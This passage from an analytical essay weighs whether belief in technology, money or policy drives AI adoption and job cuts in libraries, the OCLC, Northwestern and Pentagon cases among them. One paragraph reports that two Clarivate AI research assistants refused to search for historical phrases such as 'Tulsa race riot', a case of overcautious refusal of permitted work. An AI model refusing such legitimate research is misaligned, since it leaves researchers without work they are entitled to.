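In *An analysis of Artificial Intelligence (AI) capability in libraries and archives*, Pinar and Cox (2025) reviewed 54 case studies published between 2018 and 2024. They found that libraries and archives generally take a "cautious, incremental approach", which is not what we would expect if the belief drove their decisions. They partly attribute this caution to money, ethical concerns and regulation. Financial difficulties came up in 38 of the 54 cases, problems with data in 37 and ethical problems in 36.

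Pinar and Cox warn that their cases aren't typical, because well-funded institutions are more likely to publish and tend to write about their most innovative work. They suspect that ordinary libraries have done less with AI. The sample also leaves out any library that considered AI and hired a cataloguer instead, so it can't show how often libraries weigh the two options.

The clearest bias towards technology is in the framework Pinar and Cox used to assess the libraries. It comes from business research and counts a willingness to take risks as one of the resources an organisation needs for AI. They therefore describe the libraries' caution as "an area of limited capability". By this standard, a library that waits for evidence before automating does worse than one that automates without it, which is much like treating technology as the default.

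Their work extends an earlier review of 89 papers about AI projects in US and Canadian libraries and archives. About 55% of those papers mentioned ethics or values. The share fell to 35% when the reviewers excluded accuracy and human review, which the papers mostly treated as technical matters. These figures suggest that many project teams thought mainly about whether the software worked, but they are weak evidence of technochauvinism. A library could carefully compare software with staff and still describe its choice only in terms of cost. A paper that mentions ethics may do so only in passing, as the executives did with risks.

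Surveys of managers provide more evidence about their circumstances than about their motives. The research organisation Ithaka S+R surveyed deans and directors at four-year, non-profit US colleges and universities in November 2025 for its *US Library Survey 2025*. Of the 483 who took part, 81% named money as a constraint on the changes they wanted to make, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The next most common constraints were staff capacity and keeping existing staff.

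Lack of money can lead a library to automate, but it can also prevent it from doing so. *Key highlights from the 2025 Ithaka S+R US Library Survey* reports that 40% of leaders at baccalaureate colleges, which mainly teach undergraduates, made no internal use of AI. At doctoral universities, which usually have larger libraries, the figure was 14%. If tight budgets alone drove adoption, one would expect the smaller colleges to use AI more. The survey also found that 55% of leaders expected AI to bring staffing changes or reskilling needs within three years, but that category combines job cuts with training courses.

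Companies that sell AI to libraries have found only moderate enthusiasm for it. In a survey of 698 US library directors, OCLC's *Insider insights* found that 24% used AI daily, 40% occasionally, and 36% infrequently or not at all. Clarivate, which owns Ex Libris, reports from its own survey of librarians that confidence in AI has stalled while adoption is "deepening cautiously". If faith in technology were driving adoption, confidence would probably rise with it. Clarivate also found that librarians felt stretched and under pressure to do more with less, which is a simpler explanation for the adoption. But the librarians who answered may not be the people who choose the software.

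The Library of Congress is a strong counterexample to two of the three predictions. After a long trial against a 95% standard, it found no tool good enough to run unattended and turned to prototypes for human review. It kept its standard and changed how it planned to use the software, though a critic could still call this persistence after failure.

The library did less to meet the remaining test, a comparison with a non-technical option. Its published results compare the software's records with existing ones, but don't show how many records extra cataloguers could have produced for the same money.

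### The layoffs at OCLC and Northwestern

Mike Olson, a cataloguing librarian at the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse, treats job cuts in 2025 at OCLC and at Northwestern University in Illinois as signs that institutions are discarding cataloguers' expertise. In *Beyond Classification*, Olson (2025) blames AI, the growing power of vendors and the spread of market thinking in universities. The employers' explanations support only part of this account.

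OCLC cut about 80 jobs in Ohio in July 2025. According to Olson, OCLC attributed the cuts to "shifts in technical skill requirements", the "growing influence of artificial intelligence", and changes in higher education and libraries. OCLC also had an operating loss of $7.3 million in 2025, according to Library Technology Guides' *Library Systems Report 2026* (2026). Its revenue from library services rose from $238.5 million to $252.7 million, but its expenses were also higher. Its total staff fell from 1,334 to 1,139 over the year, so the Ohio cuts account for fewer than half of the 195 jobs lost.

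Neither source gives the number of cataloguers among them. OCLC's software began suggesting subject headings five months after the Ohio cuts. That timing is consistent with AI replacing cataloguers, but also with the company cutting costs while developing a product its customers might pay for. An employer may prefer talking about AI, which sounds forward-looking, to talking about its losses.

American Libraries' *2026 Library Systems Briefing* (2026) attributes job cuts at three other library technology suppliers, EBSCO, OCLC and SirsiDynix, to reduced library funding and other economic pressures. EBSCO cut jobs even though it had been relatively restrained about AI, according to Library Technology Guides. Ex Libris kept its workforce steady or expanded it slightly, although its owner, Clarivate, has embraced AI in all its businesses. These are too few companies to establish a pattern, but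 among them, enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to which ones cut jobs.

The case for blaming AI is weaker still at Northwestern, which eliminated about 425 positions, nearly half of them vacant. In *Reduction in Northwestern’s Workforce*, university leaders told staff that the cuts were due to a budget gap, citing healthcare costs, litigation, labour contracts, federal policy and frozen research funding. They did not mention AI. The university's *2026 Financial Update* confirms the gap, reporting an operating deficit of $147.9 million for the 2025 financial year, including the cost of legal settlements.

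Olson reports that the layoffs included Violet Fox, a cataloguer known for work on reparative description. Northwestern's leaders let each school and unit decide where to cut, so someone could have chosen Fox's job because they believed software would do the work, but Olson gives no evidence of this. The choice may show that the university undervalued cataloguing, but a manager can do that without thinking highly of computers.

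### An "AI-first" library at the Pentagon

The Defense Technical Information Center, which stores and shares the US military's research, comes closest to what we would expect if the belief drove decisions to automate. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered an "AI-first digital transformation" there and cut the civilian staff to 40 in a memo issued on 4 August, the Department of Defense's *Rationalization and Transformation of the Defense Technical Information Center* (2025). The centre had employed 154 people, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration shrinks Defense Technical Information Center staff from 154 to 40* (2025).

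Those losing their jobs were to receive notice within three weeks. The memo cites no trial of AI and doesn't compare AI with the departing staff's work. Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell DefenseScoop how the centre would use AI. Michael also listed the centre's inability to "take advantage of Artificial Intelligence" among its faults, which makes using AI a goal in itself.

The department seems to have chosen technology by default, but the memo also gives other reasons. Michael expected to save more than $25 million a year and described the cuts as part of "bureaucracy reform". The administration was cutting jobs across the federal government, including many unrelated to libraries, so these jobs might have been cut even without AI. If the AI works poorly and the department still refuses to rehire, that could be because it has faith in technology or because it never wanted the staff.

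### Vendors and past spending

Libraries sometimes get AI tools without seeking them. Library Technology Guides counts 2,835 installations of Alma, the Ex Libris system that many academic libraries use to manage their collections. Alma recently gained an AI assistant for creating metadata. Libraries often keep such systems for decades, because replacing one means moving all the data and retraining the staff. A single decision by the vendor can therefore give cataloguers at thousands of libraries an AI tool that none of those libraries has compared with hiring someone, although they can still decline to use it.

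Olson describes a 2024 conference where Ex Libris staff promoted AI in every part of their products. In other sessions, librarians shared workarounds for basic functions that had been broken for years, and said they weren't interested in the AI. This is one critic's impression, but it suggests that the seller was more enthusiastic about AI than the buyers were.

Olson also cites Aaron Tay's finding that two of Clarivate's AI research assistants refused to search for phrases such as "Tulsa race riot" and "Gaza War". A historian could have found this in a brief trial. But Amy Bourke-Waite, replying for Clarivate beneath Olson's article, said that most of the blocking came from a content filter built into Microsoft's Azure service, and that Clarivate had just made the filter less strict for all customers.

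Past spending can also keep a project going. A library can sensibly keep a mediocre system because a replacement would cost more than it is worth, but keeping the system because it was expensive is the sunk cost fallacy, since the money can't be recovered. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the library is acting on the first reason, the second, or faith in technology.

The German National Library, for example, replaced its supplier's discontinued software with its own system instead of returning the work to people. The volume of digital publications would be enough to explain the decision, though its managers may also have believed in automation or been reluctant to abandon nine years' work. The library is now reconsidering whether full automation suits every use, as one would expect if volume had been the main reason.

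Some companies outside the library world have reportedly gone further. A July newsletter from Syracuse University (2026) reported that Ford, IBM and CBA, an Australian bank, were reversing layoffs they had made because of AI. A one-line summary in a newsletter is slight evidence, but it suggests that employers who automate too eagerly can change their minds.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

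Calling technochauvinism a bias implies a tendency to err in one direction. A manager who sees that software gets half the subject headings wrong and still assumes it must be better than a cataloguer has this bias. A manager who knows the software is worse but can't afford a cataloguer does not, nor does a vendor who promotes AI because customers will pay for it.

Belief and self-interest are hard to separate, because people find it easier to believe what benefits them. A director who has promised savings has a motive to accept a flattering accuracy figure, and may do so sincerely. The director's judgement is then biased, but the promise of savings caused the bias. A more rigorous trial would help only if someone without a stake in the result ran it.

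An institution can also default to technology when nobody in it believes technology is better. Suppose a library under government limits on staff numbers, like the National Library of France, can get €100,000 for software but not permission to hire. Its director will buy the software, even if a cataloguer would have done better work for the same money. A lower opinion of computers would not change the director's decision, but letting the library spend the money on either software or staff would force it to compare them.
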